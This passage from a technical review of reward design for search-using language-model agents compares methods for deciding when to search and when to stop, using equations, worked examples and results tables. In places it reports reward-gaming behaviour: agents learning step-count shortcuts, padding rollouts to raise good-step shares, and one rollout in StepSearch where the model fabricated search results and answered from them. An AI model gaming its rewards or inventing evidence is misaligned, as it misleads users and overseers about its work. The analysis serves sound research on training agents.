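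If recall improved, the model can safely search less on new questions too. If it instead memorized answers to the training questions, the estimate of what it knows is too generous, and the penalty trains it to skip searches it will need later. Measuring accuracy without search throughout training, on held-out questions about subjects absent from the training set, would help distinguish these explanations.

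### Facts that change after training

These methods all estimate the need for a search by comparing the model's answer with a fixed reference answer. In the earlier example of the football manager, SAAS would penalize looking up the name as long as the model's answer matched the reference, and the model would keep answering from memory after the club hired someone else. These rewards don't distinguish facts that can change from facts that can't, such as a singer's birthplace.

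Memorizing retrieved facts can make this worse. Song and colleagues justify the step by assuming that everything the search engine returns is correct, but they trained their agent on a 2019 copy of Wikipedia. The model would learn any fact that has changed since then as current, and would practice stating it without searching. When they tested the finished agent on Bamboogle with live Google results, it scored 76.0% with 1.70 searches, compared with 59.2% and 1.74 searches using the stored copy, so it found better evidence with about as many searches. The test did not separate out questions whose answers had changed.

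*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates stable knowledge that an image generator can learn through training, such as the design of a flag, from knowledge that requires search because it is too rare to learn or changes faster than developers retrain the model. Rare subjects account for a large share of requests. Of the 31,537 people, characters and other visual subjects in the paper's data, 93.1% appeared in only one prompt. The method first trains the generator on what it can learn, then trains the search component to look up only the rest.

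For question answering, a similar rule would exempt questions about changeable facts from the search penalty, even when the model answers them correctly. Someone would have to identify those questions, and searching would have to be useful for them during training. A search engine that only returns pages from 2018 or 2019 can't make searching useful for these questions, because its answers are never newer than the model's.

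## Learning when the evidence is enough

The rewards described so far are mostly meant to teach a model when to start searching, which depends on what it remembers. After every search, the model must also decide whether to stop, which depends on what the searches returned. A model may correctly recognize that it doesn't know a singer's birthplace, search for it, and still misjudge whether the passage it gets back is enough to answer the question.

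In *To Search or Not to Search*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined agents step by step on NQ, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. On all three, over-search was most common at the first step, and answering too early became more common with each further step. On HotpotQA questions with two supporting paragraphs, the agent averaged 2.53 searches and its under-search rate was 40%. On questions with five or more, it averaged 2.80 searches and the rate was 70%. They count every wrong final answer as under-search, so part of the rise is due to these questions being harder. Still, the agent searched only slightly more when it needed more than twice as many paragraphs.

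### Answer now, or pay for one more search

After each search, the model can answer or pay for another search whose result it can't see in advance. Let $h$ be everything the model has read so far, $p(h)$ its chance of answering correctly at that point, and $\lambda$ the charge for a search. If $h'$ is the history after the next search, the value of the best choice is

$$V(h) = \max\{\,p(h),\;\; \mathbb{E}[V(h')] - \lambda\,\}$$

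where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the results that the search might return. The model should answer when the first term is larger.

An invented version of the fragrance question allows at most three searches and sets $\lambda$ to 0.05. The first search finds the singer's name, and the model then has a 30% chance of giving her birthplace correctly from memory. The second search has a 60% chance of finding the birthplace, which raises the chance of a correct answer to 95%. Otherwise it returns irrelevant passages and the chance stays at 30%. A third search with a reworded query also has a 60% chance of success if the second failed, and adds nothing if the second succeeded.

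| Result of the second search | Value of answering now | Value of searching again |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace found | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 |
| Nothing useful | 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.64 |

The model should stop after two searches if it found the birthplace and search again if it didn't. Any number of searches chosen in advance does worse.

| Rule | Accuracy | Average searches | Accuracy minus charges |
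|---|---|---|---|
| Always one search | 30.0% | 1 | 0.25 |
| Always two | 69.0% | 2 | 0.59 |
| Always three | 84.6% | 3 | 0.70 |
| Stop when the birthplace appears | 84.6% | 2.4 | 0.73 |

The earlier marginal rule, $p(n+1) - p(n) > \lambda$, would lead to three searches every time, because the third adds 15.6 points of accuracy on average. But the gain is 39 points after a failed second search and zero after a successful one.

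To follow the better rule, a model has to estimate both its chance of answering correctly now and the value of searching further. In *Stop-RAG*, Park, Cho and Lee (2025) argue that a stopping rule trained only on the quality of the current answer can go wrong. If the model has all the evidence it needs but also many irrelevant passages, its answer may score badly. The rule then triggers another search, which adds more noise.

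Park and colleagues train a small separate network to predict the current answer score and the best score at any later point. To create the training data, they ran a search pipeline for ten rounds on each question, sampled eight answers at each point, and scored them by word overlap with the reference. At test time, the pipeline stops when the predicted current score exceeds the predicted best later score by a threshold. Because the training target uses the best later score in hindsight and includes no penalty for searching, it overstates the value of continuing, though tuning the threshold can partly correct for this.

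On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the network made 5.1 searches per question and got 68.2% of answers right. When Park and colleagues instead prompted the language model to decide when to stop, it made 5.0 searches and got 64.9% right, the same accuracy as running all ten rounds. Because the two methods made almost the same number of searches, most of the network's gain must have come from stopping at better moments. The benefit was much smaller on CoRAG, another pipeline, whose developers had trained its answering model on a fixed number of rounds. There the network gained at most 0.6 points over the fixed number of rounds, and on HotpotQA it lost 0.3.

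### Why a penalty on the whole rollout teaches stopping weakly

With a per-call penalty, each rollout gets a single reward. In the worked example, a correct rollout that needed its third search earns 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.85. A correct rollout that found the birthplace on its second search and then searched again also earns 0.85, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the third search was needed.

GRPO also gives every query in a rollout the same advantage. Training can reveal which query was redundant only through comparison with other rollouts that ran the useful queries and skipped the rest, and rollouts often differ from the first query onward. PPO can in principle separate the calls, because it uses a second model to predict the reward at each point, and a wasted search lowers that prediction by 0.05. But this drop is small compared with the uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct.

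SAAS compares each rollout with the fewest calls in any correct rollout, which helps only partly. Unless the answer was a lucky guess, that minimum shows that the model can answer correctly with that many searches when they go well. It doesn't show whether another rollout, with different queries and results, had enough evidence at the same point. If the model attempts the example question four times and follows the best rule each time, there is a 97% chance that at least one rollout answers correctly after two searches. SAAS would then penalize any rollout that made a third search, even though that rollout needed it.

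### The smallest sufficient depth

*AutoSearch* (Sun, Chong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the smallest sufficient search depth separately for each rollout. During training, the model writes an intermediate answer after every search, using only what it has read so far. The sufficient depth $t_c$ is the number of searches after which this answer first matches the reference.

Each search up to $t_c$ earns $0.4/t_c - 0.05$, for a total of $0.4 - 0.05\,t_c$. Each search after $t_c$ lowers the reward by 0.1. If no intermediate answer is correct, each search earns 0.025, which slightly encourages the model to keep searching. In the worked example, a rollout that needed three searches earns 0.25 and one that wasted its third earns 0.20, so the two no longer get the same reward. The model also gets a separate quality reward for any improvement in the intermediate answer's word overlap with the reference.

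The method teaches the model when to stop searching, but not whether to search at all. The first intermediate answer comes after the first search, so training never tests whether the model could have answered without one. By the paper's formulas, a correct rollout with one search can earn 2.45 in total, including the quality reward, while a correct rollout with no search earns 1.1. Consistent with this, the 7B agent averaged 1.04 searches on TriviaQA, although it could probably have answered many of those questions from memory.

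Averaged over six test sets, the 7B agent scored 48.0% with 1.27 searches, compared with 46.8% and 2.36 for Search-R1. It scored 4.9 points higher than Search-R1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.0 lower on HotpotQA. The 3B agent scored 44.3%, against 32.9% for Search-R1, but the two made similar numbers of searches (1.36 and 1.52), so better stopping can't explain much of that gap. The comparison agents may also have been weak, since two 3B HiPRAG agents in the same table scored 13.1% and 7.9%.

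Without the efficiency reward, the 3B agent made 3.28 searches and scored 43.3%. This test overstates how much the efficiency reward reduces searching compared with ordinary training, because the test kept the quality reward, which pushes the model to search more.

Sun and colleagues gave the rewards at each step and trained with PPO. They found comparable accuracy when they added the rewards into one total per rollout and trained with GRPO. A single reward for the whole rollout can therefore work if its calculation separates needed searches from wasted ones. They did not compare this summed reward with a plain per-call penalty in the same setup.

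### Comparing two continuations from the same point

In Decision Boundary Alignment for Deep Search agents (DAS), Zhang and colleagues change one of an agent's decisions to search or answer and keep everything before it the same. Where the agent searched, they instruct it to answer instead, and if the answer is correct, they classify the search as over-search. Where the agent gave a wrong final answer, they instruct it to keep searching and use the improved continuation as a correction. DAS turns these cases into pairs of a preferred and a rejected continuation.

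It then applies Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the history up to the decision, $y_c$ the preferred continuation and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original agent, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant of 0.3. Both continuations start from the same history, so the difference between them comes from the decision to search or answer. A penalty on a whole rollout can't isolate that decision.

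Zhang and colleagues trained 7B and 14B search agents on 20,000 examples from NQ and HotpotQA. The table shows the 7B agent's accuracy, with searches per question in brackets.

| Training pairs | NQ | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 (2.01) | 40.7 (2.64) | 45.7 (3.20) |
| Over-search and under-search | 39.4 (1.90) | 41.4 (2.57) | 47.8 (3.11) |
| Over-search only | 39.2 (1.76) | 41.2 (2.41) | 47.6 (2.95) |
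| Under-search only | 38.7 (2.22) | 40.9 (2.86) | 46.1 (3.41) |

The gains are small. Training on both kinds of pair cut searches by 3% to 6% and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method needs both kinds, but training on over-search pairs alone kept almost all of the accuracy gain and saved more searches. Adding the under-search pairs raised accuracy by 0.2 points, which could be noise, and added about 0.15 searches per question.

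### Learning the reason to stop

A model can appear to have learned when to stop when it has only learned a shortcut, such as answering after a certain number of steps. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports this in medical diagnosis, where one model questions a simulated patient and a 3B model decides when the conversation contains enough information. After ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good and bad moments to stop, the 3B model became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said.

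CaRT (Counterfactuals and Reasoning for Termination) removes the shortcut by building pairs of nearly identical conversations. It has three steps:

1. Find a question and answer that raise a separate diagnostic model's success rate by at least 50%. The right decision after that exchange is to stop.
2. Replace only that exchange with another that leaves the success rate below 30%. The right decision is now to continue.
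3. Have GPT-4o write a reason for each decision, and train the model on the reasons and decisions together.

Both conversations have the same length, so length can't predict the right decision. The trained model had a higher diagnostic success rate than a rule that always stopped after the model's average number of questions. The untrained model and the one given ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as that rule, but worse than it on dermatology cases unlike the training data.

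The evidence that the written reasons help is less clear. Liu and colleagues tested the models on 102 conversations, half with sufficient information and half with the crucial exchange replaced. The model trained on pairs without reasons chose correctly 84.9% of the time, and the full method 66.3%. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states was more accurate for the full method, 77.4% to 64.5%, but its test set had about 31 conversations, so the gap is four conversations.

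Liu and colleagues tested CaRT on diagnosis and mathematics, not on web search. The method needs moments when one new fact sharply improves the answer. Multi-step search questions often have such moments, for example when a passage names a birthplace the agent needs. A per-call penalty might encourage the same kind of shortcut in search agents, because it depends only on the number of calls. IKEA's 3B agents, which searched about once per question, may have learned such a shortcut.

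### Asking for an answer after every search

*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) measured how many searches better stopping could save without changing the agent. Luo ran a 7B Search-R1 agent on 200 HotpotQA questions with at most four searches each. Before the first search and after every retrieval, the same model also answered the question from the passages found so far. Luo kept these answers out of the rollout, so they didn't affect what the agent did next.

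The agent made 143 of its 523 searches (27.3%) when this probe could already give the right answer. At most 37 of these were first searches, because the probe answered only 37 questions correctly before any retrieval. In at least 106 cases, then, the agent had already searched at least once and failed to stop. The 143 searches fell on 70 questions. The agent still answered 60 of these correctly, so the extra searches there were unnecessary. On the other ten, it finished with a wrong answer after having the right one available.

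An ideal rule with access to the correct answers could have removed 131 searches without changing the agent's accuracy of 46.5%, leaving about two searches per question. Using exactly two searches for every question gave 43.0%. Stopping each question at its first correct probe answer would have raised accuracy to 51.5%, or ten more correct answers out of 200 questions.

Luo then trained a 2B model as a judge to achieve some of this saving without access to the correct answers. After each search, it predicts whether the evidence is sufficient and lists what is missing. On 800 other HotpotQA questions, the judge cut searches from 2,081 to 2,004, or 3.7%. Six answers went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. The judge therefore saved about 15 searches per net correct answer lost, roughly the same rate as the 3B PPO agent that Wang and colleagues trained with their multiplicative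 penalty.

The judge stopped the agent early on 69 questions, and on 27 of these the probe could not yet produce the right answer. Most of these stops did not lower accuracy, often because the agent would have answered wrongly anyway. The judge stopped safely on only 42 of the 294 questions where that was possible.

A judge that ranks states well can still stop badly, because one mistaken stop ends the rollout. If a judge wrongly approves 10% of insufficient states, a rollout that passes through three of them will stop too early 27% of the time. In an exploratory test, Luo trained a judge to give only a yes or no. It ranked states better than the untrained model (average precision of 0.828 against 0.732), but it cut searches from 2.64 to 1.43 per question and lowered accuracy from 36.5% to 31.5%. Training the judge to also list the missing information raised accuracy to 35.5%, with 2.39 searches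 per question.

### The right answer and the evidence for it

AutoSearch, DAS and the probe all treat a correct answer as the sign that a model could have stopped searching. Luo notes that a correct answer does not mean the evidence is complete. A question is answerable if the model can produce the right answer from what it has read and what it remembers. The evidence is sufficient if the retrieved passages support every fact that the answer depends on. In the fragrance example, the question can be answerable or unanswerable whether or not the evidence is sufficient.

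| | Passages support every fact | A fact is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | They name the singer and her birthplace | They name the singer, and the model recalls or guesses McComb |
| Wrong answer | They contain both facts, but the model picks a town from an irrelevant passage | They name the singer, and the model guesses Houston |

The top right cell is harmless if the model reliably remembers the fact. If it guessed, or if the fact has changed since training, a method that rewards stopping there teaches the model to give answers it can't support. The difference between remembering and guessing matters most on questions with few possible answers. Zhang and colleagues found over-search on 73.8% of HotpotQA's comparison questions, such as which of two people was born first, and on 31.9% of questions that chain facts. They attribute the gap to redundant searching, but lucky guesses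 between two options may also explain part of it.

Some stopping rules check whether the model's answer has stopped changing. *TASR* (2026) stops when the model repeats its previous answer and its calibrated confidence margin is above 0.25. Without the confidence condition, this rule could fail in the worked example. If the second search finds nothing useful, the model has no reason to change its answer and may repeat its guess, even though a third search would be most useful at that point. *HEPUKE* (Shang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a system for analyzing particle physics experiments, combines the stability of the answer with a prediction of how much the next search will change it. It also prevents stopping when a search returns no documents. Its rule cut search rounds on HotpotQA by 14.5%, but answer quality fell somewhat.

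*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) checks the evidence instead of the answer. It lists one claim for each fact a question requires, and a 3B verifier compares each claim with the retrieved sentences. The agent may stop only when every claim has a retrieved sentence that fully supports it. In one version, the claims come from the dataset's annotations, which a deployed system wouldn't have. In the other, a 3B model writes them from the question alone.

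On HotpotQA, a 3B agent that usually ran to its limit of eight rounds went from 5.71 search rounds to 3.15 with the annotated claims, while its accuracy fell from 30.6% to 29.7%. With the generated claims, it used 18% fewer rounds. A 7B agent, guided by a prompt and not trained with search rewards, had the opposite problem, stopping before the evidence covered every claim on 51% of HotpotQA questions. Roh and Han made it continue on those questions until the claims had support or it reached the limit, and accuracy on them rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Running all eight rounds gave 31.1%, so searching after the evidence was complete didn't help. Accuracy rose by 26.2 points on the questions where the agent went on to find the missing support and by 2.7 on the rest.

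The 16.2% also measures how often a model answers correctly without complete evidence. These answers may come from memory, partial evidence or guesses, though the verifier may also have missed some support.

In these tests, the agent searched a small collection that always contained the supporting paragraphs for its question. When the 3B agent searched all of Wikipedia, the verifier found support for every claim on only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions, down from 67.6%, and the rule saved 4% of the rounds. Accuracy was 39.1% on those fully supported questions, compared with 10.9% over all questions. The other fully supported answers did not match the reference because the verifier accepted weak support, or because the answering model misread good evidence or phrased a correct answer differently.

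## When finding evidence is rewarded and searching is charged

An outcome reward gives nothing to a rollout that found the right page and then misread it. In the fragrance example, an agent that retrieved Britney Spears's biography and then named the wrong town would score 0, the same as an agent that guessed wrong without searching. Many designers therefore add coverage credit, a reward for retrieving the documents or facts that support the answer. This lets a model that rarely answers correctly still learn which searches were useful. It also makes the model less likely to stop searching before it has learned to search well.

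Coverage credit and a per-call penalty conflict when the model already knows a fact. The page stating the fact still counts as a supporting document, so the credit rewards the model for fetching it, even though the penalty is meant to discourage that search.

### The combined reward and its break-even condition

The simplest combination is

$$r = c + \gamma g - \lambda n$$

where $c$ again marks a correct answer, $\lambda$ is the charge for each of the $n$ calls, $g$ is the share of supporting documents that the rollout found, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the credit. With $g(n)$ as the expected coverage after $n$ calls, the expected reward is $p(n) + \gamma g(n) - \lambda n$. One more call raises it if

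$$[p(n+1) - p(n)] + \gamma\,[g(n+1) - g(n)] > \lambda$$

This is the earlier marginal rule with one added term. A search that doesn't improve the answer at all can now pay for itself.

Suppose the fragrance question has two supporting documents, one naming the singer and one giving her birthplace. The model already knows that the singer is Britney Spears. With $\gamma = 0.4$, it earns 0.2 for finding each document. A search for the singer is certain to find the first document. In this version the birthplace is hard to find, so a search for it has a 25% chance of success. Finding it would raise the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 90%.

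| Search | Gain in accuracy | Coverage credit | Total | Pays at λ = 0.1 | Pays at λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer (already known) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Yes | No |
| Birthplace (needed, uncertain) | 0.175 | 0.05 | 0.225 | Yes | No |

With the smaller penalty, the model still gains reward by looking up a name it already knows. The larger penalty discourages that search, but also the birthplace search the model needs. Only a penalty between 0.20 and 0.225 discourages the first and keeps the second. If the birthplace search had a 20% chance of success, its total before the penalty would be 0.18, less than that of the useless search, and no single λ could remove only the useless search. Without coverage credit, the birthplace search would be worth 0.14 and the useless one 0, so any positive λ below 0.14 would remove only the useless search.

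A search that is certain to find the page for a known fact earns $\gamma/N$, where $N$ is the number of supporting documents, so the penalty λ must exceed $\gamma/N$ to discourage it. With $\gamma = 0.4$, that threshold is 0.2 for two documents and 0.1 for four. A fixed λ of 0.15 would therefore encourage looking up known facts on questions with two supporting documents and discourage it on questions with four.

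The same threshold matters when the answer is wrong. At λ = 0.1, a rollout that finds both documents in two searches but misreads them scores 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, while an immediate wrong guess scores 0. At λ = 0.25, the rollout that searches scores −0.1, so guessing scores higher. A penalty large enough to stop the needless search therefore also removes the incentive to find evidence that coverage credit was meant to provide on questions the model gets wrong.

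GRPO makes the threshold sharper. Suppose two of four correct rollouts recall the singer and search once, while the other two search for both facts. Their rewards differ by $0.2 - \lambda$, and normalization keeps only the sign of that difference. At λ = 0.19, the rollouts that searched twice get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, as they would with no penalty, while at λ = 0.21 the signs reverse.

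### StepSearch and the charge for repeated evidence

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, charge for retrieving the same passages again, and a search that returns new passages costs nothing. They trained 3B and 7B models with PPO on about 19,000 MuSiQue questions, for which the supporting documents are known. Search number $t$ earns its information gain minus a redundancy penalty:

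$$r^t = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(s_i^t - m_i^t,\,0)}_{\text{information gain}} \; - \; \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}(d_j^t \in H^{t-1})}_{\text{redundancy penalty}}$$

Here $s_i^t$ is the similarity between supporting document $i$ and the closest passage the search returned, measured by shared words, with rare words counting more. The term $m_i^t$ is the highest similarity that earlier searches reached for the same document, so only an improvement is rewarded. The penalty is the share of the $K$ returned passages that are already in $H^{t-1}$, the set of all previously retrieved passages.

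Because each similarity is at most 1 and $m_i^t$ never falls, the total information gain over a rollout cannot exceed 1, however many searches the model makes. A search that returns only previously retrieved passages receives a penalty of 1. In an example from early in training, the agent looked up a historic district, found its page, and then searched for the district's location. Two of the second search's three results had already appeared in the first, so its penalty is about 0.67.

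The penalty doesn't discourage a model's first search for a fact it already knows. In the fragrance example, retrieving the page that names the singer would earn up to 0.5 and incur no penalty. StepSearch's format rule also requires at least one search. Answers in the wrong format earn no answer reward, so a model that answers correctly from memory without searching gets 0 for its answer.

Another reward, given once per rollout, measures how closely the agent's queries match reference queries prepared with GPT-4o. Training was more likely to go wrong when Wang and colleagues used this as the only reward for the search process. In one rollout, the model wrote a malformed query that the software did not run, then invented search results about Otto von Bismarck and answered from them.

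The table gives average exact-match accuracy on the four multi-step test sets, calculated from the published results. Unlike the 3B runs, the 7B runs also included the reward for query wording, so comparisons are fair only within a column.

| Reward for each search | 7B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 18.0 |
| Redundancy penalty only | 34.0 | 19.0 |
| Information gain only | 31.5 | 29.8 |
| Both | 36.2 | 30.0 |

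On the 3B model, information gain accounts for almost all of the improvement. On the 7B model, it did not help without the redundancy penalty, but the two together added 3.8 points. One explanation is that the smaller model mainly had to learn to find the documents, while the larger one could already find them and gained from not repeating itself. Each setting was run only once, so chance could also account for part of the difference. These comparisons measure accuracy, not the number of searches, so they don't show how much extra searching the information gain caused.

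StepSearch's gain over Search-R1 also depended on model size. The 3B agent averaged 29.4% against Search-R1's 19.4%, and the 7B agent averaged 36.2% against 35.5%. On HotpotQA, which was in Search-R1's training data but not StepSearch's, the 7B agent scored 5.2 points lower than Search-R1.

### HiPRAG and the share of good steps

HiPRAG, the method of Wu and colleagues that sorts each step into good, over-search or under-search, pays for the share of good steps and not for documents. Its reward is

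$$R = (1-\lambda_f)\,c + \lambda_f f + \lambda_p\, c f\, \frac{N_{\text{good}}}{N_{\text{steps}}}$$

where $f$ is 1 if the output follows the required format. With $\lambda_f = 0.2$ and $\lambda_p = 0.4$, a correct, well-formatted rollout earns 1 plus up to 0.4, and a wrong one earns at most 0.2. The bonus depends on both correctness and format, so it works like a correctness gate.

This reward handles the known fact better than coverage credit does. If the model recalls the singer and searches for the birthplace, both steps are good and the rollout gets a reward of 1.4. If it searches for both, the first search counts as over-search, because the model can answer that query from memory, and the reward is 1.2.

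Recalling loses its advantage when the model isn't sure. Let $p$ be the chance that its memory of the singer is right, and assume that searching always gives the right answer. The average reward is $1.4p + 0.2(1-p)$ for recalling the name and $1.2p + 1.4(1-p)$ for searching, since the search counts as good whenever the memory was wrong. Recalling is better only if $p$ is above 86%. In a rollout with four steps, one bad step lowers the reward by 0.1 instead of 0.2, which raises the threshold to 92%, so long rollouts push the model harder towards searching.

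The share of good steps can also rise when the searches are no better. A rollout with two good steps and one needless search earns 1.27. Adding a correct but unnecessary reasoning step raises the share from 2/3 to 3/4 and the reward to 1.30. Repeating a useful search can have the same effect, because the over-search check doesn't account for what the agent has already retrieved.

Wu and colleagues separated the two halves of the bonus on a 3B model trained with PPO. Accuracy here is the share of answers that contain the reference answer.

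| Steps that the bonus covers | Accuracy | Over-search rate | Under-search rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| Searches only | 58.8 | 4.9 | 52.7 |
| Steps without search only | 63.3 | 6.6 | 16.9 |
| Both | 64.1 | 4.9 | 38.1 |

On its own, discouraging needless searches made the model more hesitant to search and slightly less accurate. Most of the accuracy gain came from penalizing errors in steps without a search. Accuracy also depended on the size of the bonus, $\lambda_p$. It was 59.6% at 0.2, little better than with no bonus, and 62.5% at 0.6. The researchers think a large bonus favors short, cautious plans because the share of good steps then dominates the comparison between correct rollouts.

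The paper's main result is that the over-search rate fell from over 27% in earlier agents to 2.3%. Little of that fall comes from the bonus. The team's agents trained in the same format without the bonus already had rates between 3.8% and 8.4%, compared with 2.3% to 6.2% with it. The rest of the fall comes from the new format and the different way of measuring over-search. The effect on the number of searches looks larger. The 3B agent averaged 1.75 searches per question, against 2.45 for Search-R1 and 2.15 for the confidence-based method from *Search Wisely*.

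### Surplus evidence and page openings

Two other designs penalize something other than the search itself. MemRetriever gives a bonus for dropping surplus evidence and a penalty for dropping evidence that the model needs. Dropping evidence happens after the search, so it saves context space but not search calls. If the penalty is four times the bonus, dropping a passage raises the expected reward only when there is less than a 20% chance that the model needs it.

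SearchMaster penalizes opening too many pages, which it measures by the ratio of page openings to searches. A search engine on the open web returns links, and reading each page takes time and context. But a ratio has the same weakness as HiPRAG's share of good steps. An agent that opens six pages after two searches has a ratio of 3, and a third search lowers it to 2 although the agent has read just as much. The penalty needs to be combined with a separate one for searches, so that agents don't gain by adding searches to lower the ratio.

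### Does credit for steps increase searching?

A model can learn to search every time without being rewarded for individual steps. Tang and colleagues found that the 7B StepSearch and HiPRAG agents, which were rewarded for steps, searched on 99.9% and 100% of the questions that the model could answer without search, compared with 82.8% for Search-R1. But the team's own agent, trained with an outcome reward alone, also reached 100% and made more searches per question than StepSearch or HiPRAG.

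StepSearch's format rule is enough to explain its 99.9%, since a rollout without a search earned no answer reward in training. HiPRAG's result is more surprising, because its reward explicitly favors recalling a known fact. The high threshold for recalling may be part of the reason.

Sun and colleagues ran a fairer test by changing only the credit in AutoSearch, which rewards each improvement in the model's intermediate answer. When they removed this quality reward from a 3B agent, searches per question on Bamboogle fell from 1.83 to 1.25, and word overlap with the reference answers fell by 2.0 points on Bamboogle and 7.3 on HotpotQA.

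Credit for progress increased searching, but much of the extra searching seems to have been useful. The agent could already answer correctly before its final search on 2.4% of Bamboogle questions with the quality reward, compared with 0.4% without it. This increase is small relative to the rise in searches, although AutoSearch also penalizes searches made after the first correct intermediate answer, which would have limited the increase. The experiment provides little evidence about credit for documents, because a passage can earn coverage credit without improving the answer.

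### Conflicting measurements of HiPRAG

Tang's and Sun's teams disagree about how much HiPRAG searches. The table shows searches per question for agents built on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models.

| Measured by | Size | Search-R1 | StepSearch | HiPRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 3B | 2.45 | not reported | 1.75 |
| Sun and colleagues | 3B | 1.91 | 1.82 | 1.49 |
| Tang and colleagues | 3B | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.89 |
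| Sun and colleagues | 7B | 2.24 | 2.08 | 1.39 |
| Tang and colleagues | 7B | 1.25 | 1.69 | 2.19 |

In Sun's tests, HiPRAG searches least of the three and Search-R1 most, but in Tang's tests the order is reversed. Any explanation of the difference between the two sets of tests has to cover Search-R1 as well as HiPRAG.

Both teams searched the 2018 copy of Wikipedia with the same retrieval model, returned three passages per search, and trained on NQ and HotpotQA, so none of these can be the cause. Sun's team left out MuSiQue, where agents search most, but Tang's average for the 7B HiPRAG agent would still be 2.14 without it.

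The prompt is a more likely cause. HiPRAG trains the model to write marked steps, and its prompt defines two kinds, one with a search and one that uses only the model's own reasoning. The example rollouts that Sun's team prints follow this format. Tang's team lists a single search prompt for its experiments, close to Search-R1's. It allows any number of searches and has no separate format for a step without one. If the team gave this prompt to the HiPRAG agent, the agent lost the format in which it had learned to rely on memory, while Search-R1 kept a familiar one. That would account for the order in Tang's results, but the paper doesn't explain how the team trained or prompted the agents it compared.

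The gap could also come from differences between training runs. Sun's team reproduced all the comparison agents itself, and two runs of the same method can produce agents that search differently. On TriviaQA, its 7B HiPRAG agent averaged 0.97 searches per question, so it must have answered some questions without searching. Tang's averaged 2.04 on the same test set and searched on every question that the model could answer from memory. Running one trained HiPRAG agent with both prompts would show how much of the gap comes from the prompt.

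The scoring rules also explain a separate disagreement about accuracy. Sun's team counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. In one example, the question is whether two universities are both public, and the reference answer is "Yes". The HiPRAG agent replied with a 14-word sentence that began with "Yes" and repeated the names of both universities. This fails an exact match and scores 0.13 for word overlap by the team's formula. HiPRAG's training reward counts it as correct because the sentence contains the reference answer, so the reward did not encourage short answers.

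Strict scoring can therefore make a HiPRAG agent look much worse than it is. Sun's 3B agent scored 7.9% under strict scoring, while Wu's scored 64.1% under the looser rule. Tang's 3B agent scored 43.6% when GPT-4 judged whether answers were equivalent. Strict scoring may also lower Sun's over-search ratio for HiPRAG, which counts only questions the agent could answer correctly before its final search, but it does not affect the number of searches.

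On the whole, the evidence suggests that HiPRAG's reward reduces searching when the agent runs in its own format. Wu and Sun both measured this reduction at 3B, and Sun also measured it at 7B. Tang's results suggest that the reduction may not hold when the prompt changes.

### Changing what earns the credit

The worked example suggests fixing this by giving coverage credit only for documents whose facts the model couldn't state without searching. In the fragrance question, only the page with the birthplace then earns credit, so a penalty of 0.05 is enough to discourage looking up the singer. The value of the uncertain birthplace search rises to 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.4) = 0.275, so a wide range of penalties would still leave it worthwhile.

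HiPRAG is the closest tested version of this idea, though its over-search check needs two extra model calls for every search. Its ablation supports the combined bonus, but the part that discourages searching for what the model already knows did not raise accuracy by itself.

IGPO, a method that *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes, needs no list of supporting documents. After each turn it computes the probability that the model would generate the true answer, $P_t$, and rewards the change:

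$$r_t = \log P_t - \log P_{t-1}$$

Retrieving a page about a known fact should barely change $P_t$, so it should earn almost no reward. The changes in $\log P_t$ over a rollout add up to $\log P_{\text{last}} - \log P_{\text{first}}$, so extra searches add credit only if they make the true answer more likely. Because of the logarithm, though, a search that raises the probability from 0.01% to 0.02% earns as much as one that raises it from 40% to 80%.

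Of the remedies, rewarding only new evidence has the clearest ablation, in StepSearch. A model can't earn credit for the same page twice, and the penalty for repeats helped the 7B model. However, a model can still earn credit the first time it retrieves a fact it already knows. AutoSearch has a smaller penalty of 0.05 for repeated retrieval, but Sun and colleagues tested it only by removing it together with the outcome and format rewards, so its own effect is unknown.

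Other designs limit how much credit a step can earn. *IG-Search* (2026) estimates the information gain of each search by comparing what it returned with random passages. It then ignores values close to zero and applies a soft limit to large ones. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) normalizes step credit within each rollout and clips the result. Both papers present these operations as ways to keep the training signal stable or comparable across tasks, rather than as ways to reduce searches.

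Normalizing search credits within a rollout could reduce searching even without an explicit penalty. Suppose three searches receive credits of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting the rollout's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns these into +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, so the useless third search gets a negative value. The model also can't raise its total credit by searching more, because the normalized values always sum to zero. But if the first search retrieved a fact the model already knew, that search would still get +0.71.

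A simple cap on total credit has the same gap. The worked example already caps the credit at 0.4, and at λ = 0.1 the model still gains by looking up the singer. The cap prevents that only if it brings the credit for one document below the penalty for one call. *PiCA* (2026) instead combines step credit with a penalty that has an exponential growth factor between 1 and 1.5. If the penalty grows with each call, one that starts at 0.1 with a factor of 1.5 reaches 0.34 by the fourth. The penalty is then small for early searches, while the model looks for evidence, but if a question needs four searches, the largest penalty falls on the one that completes the answer.

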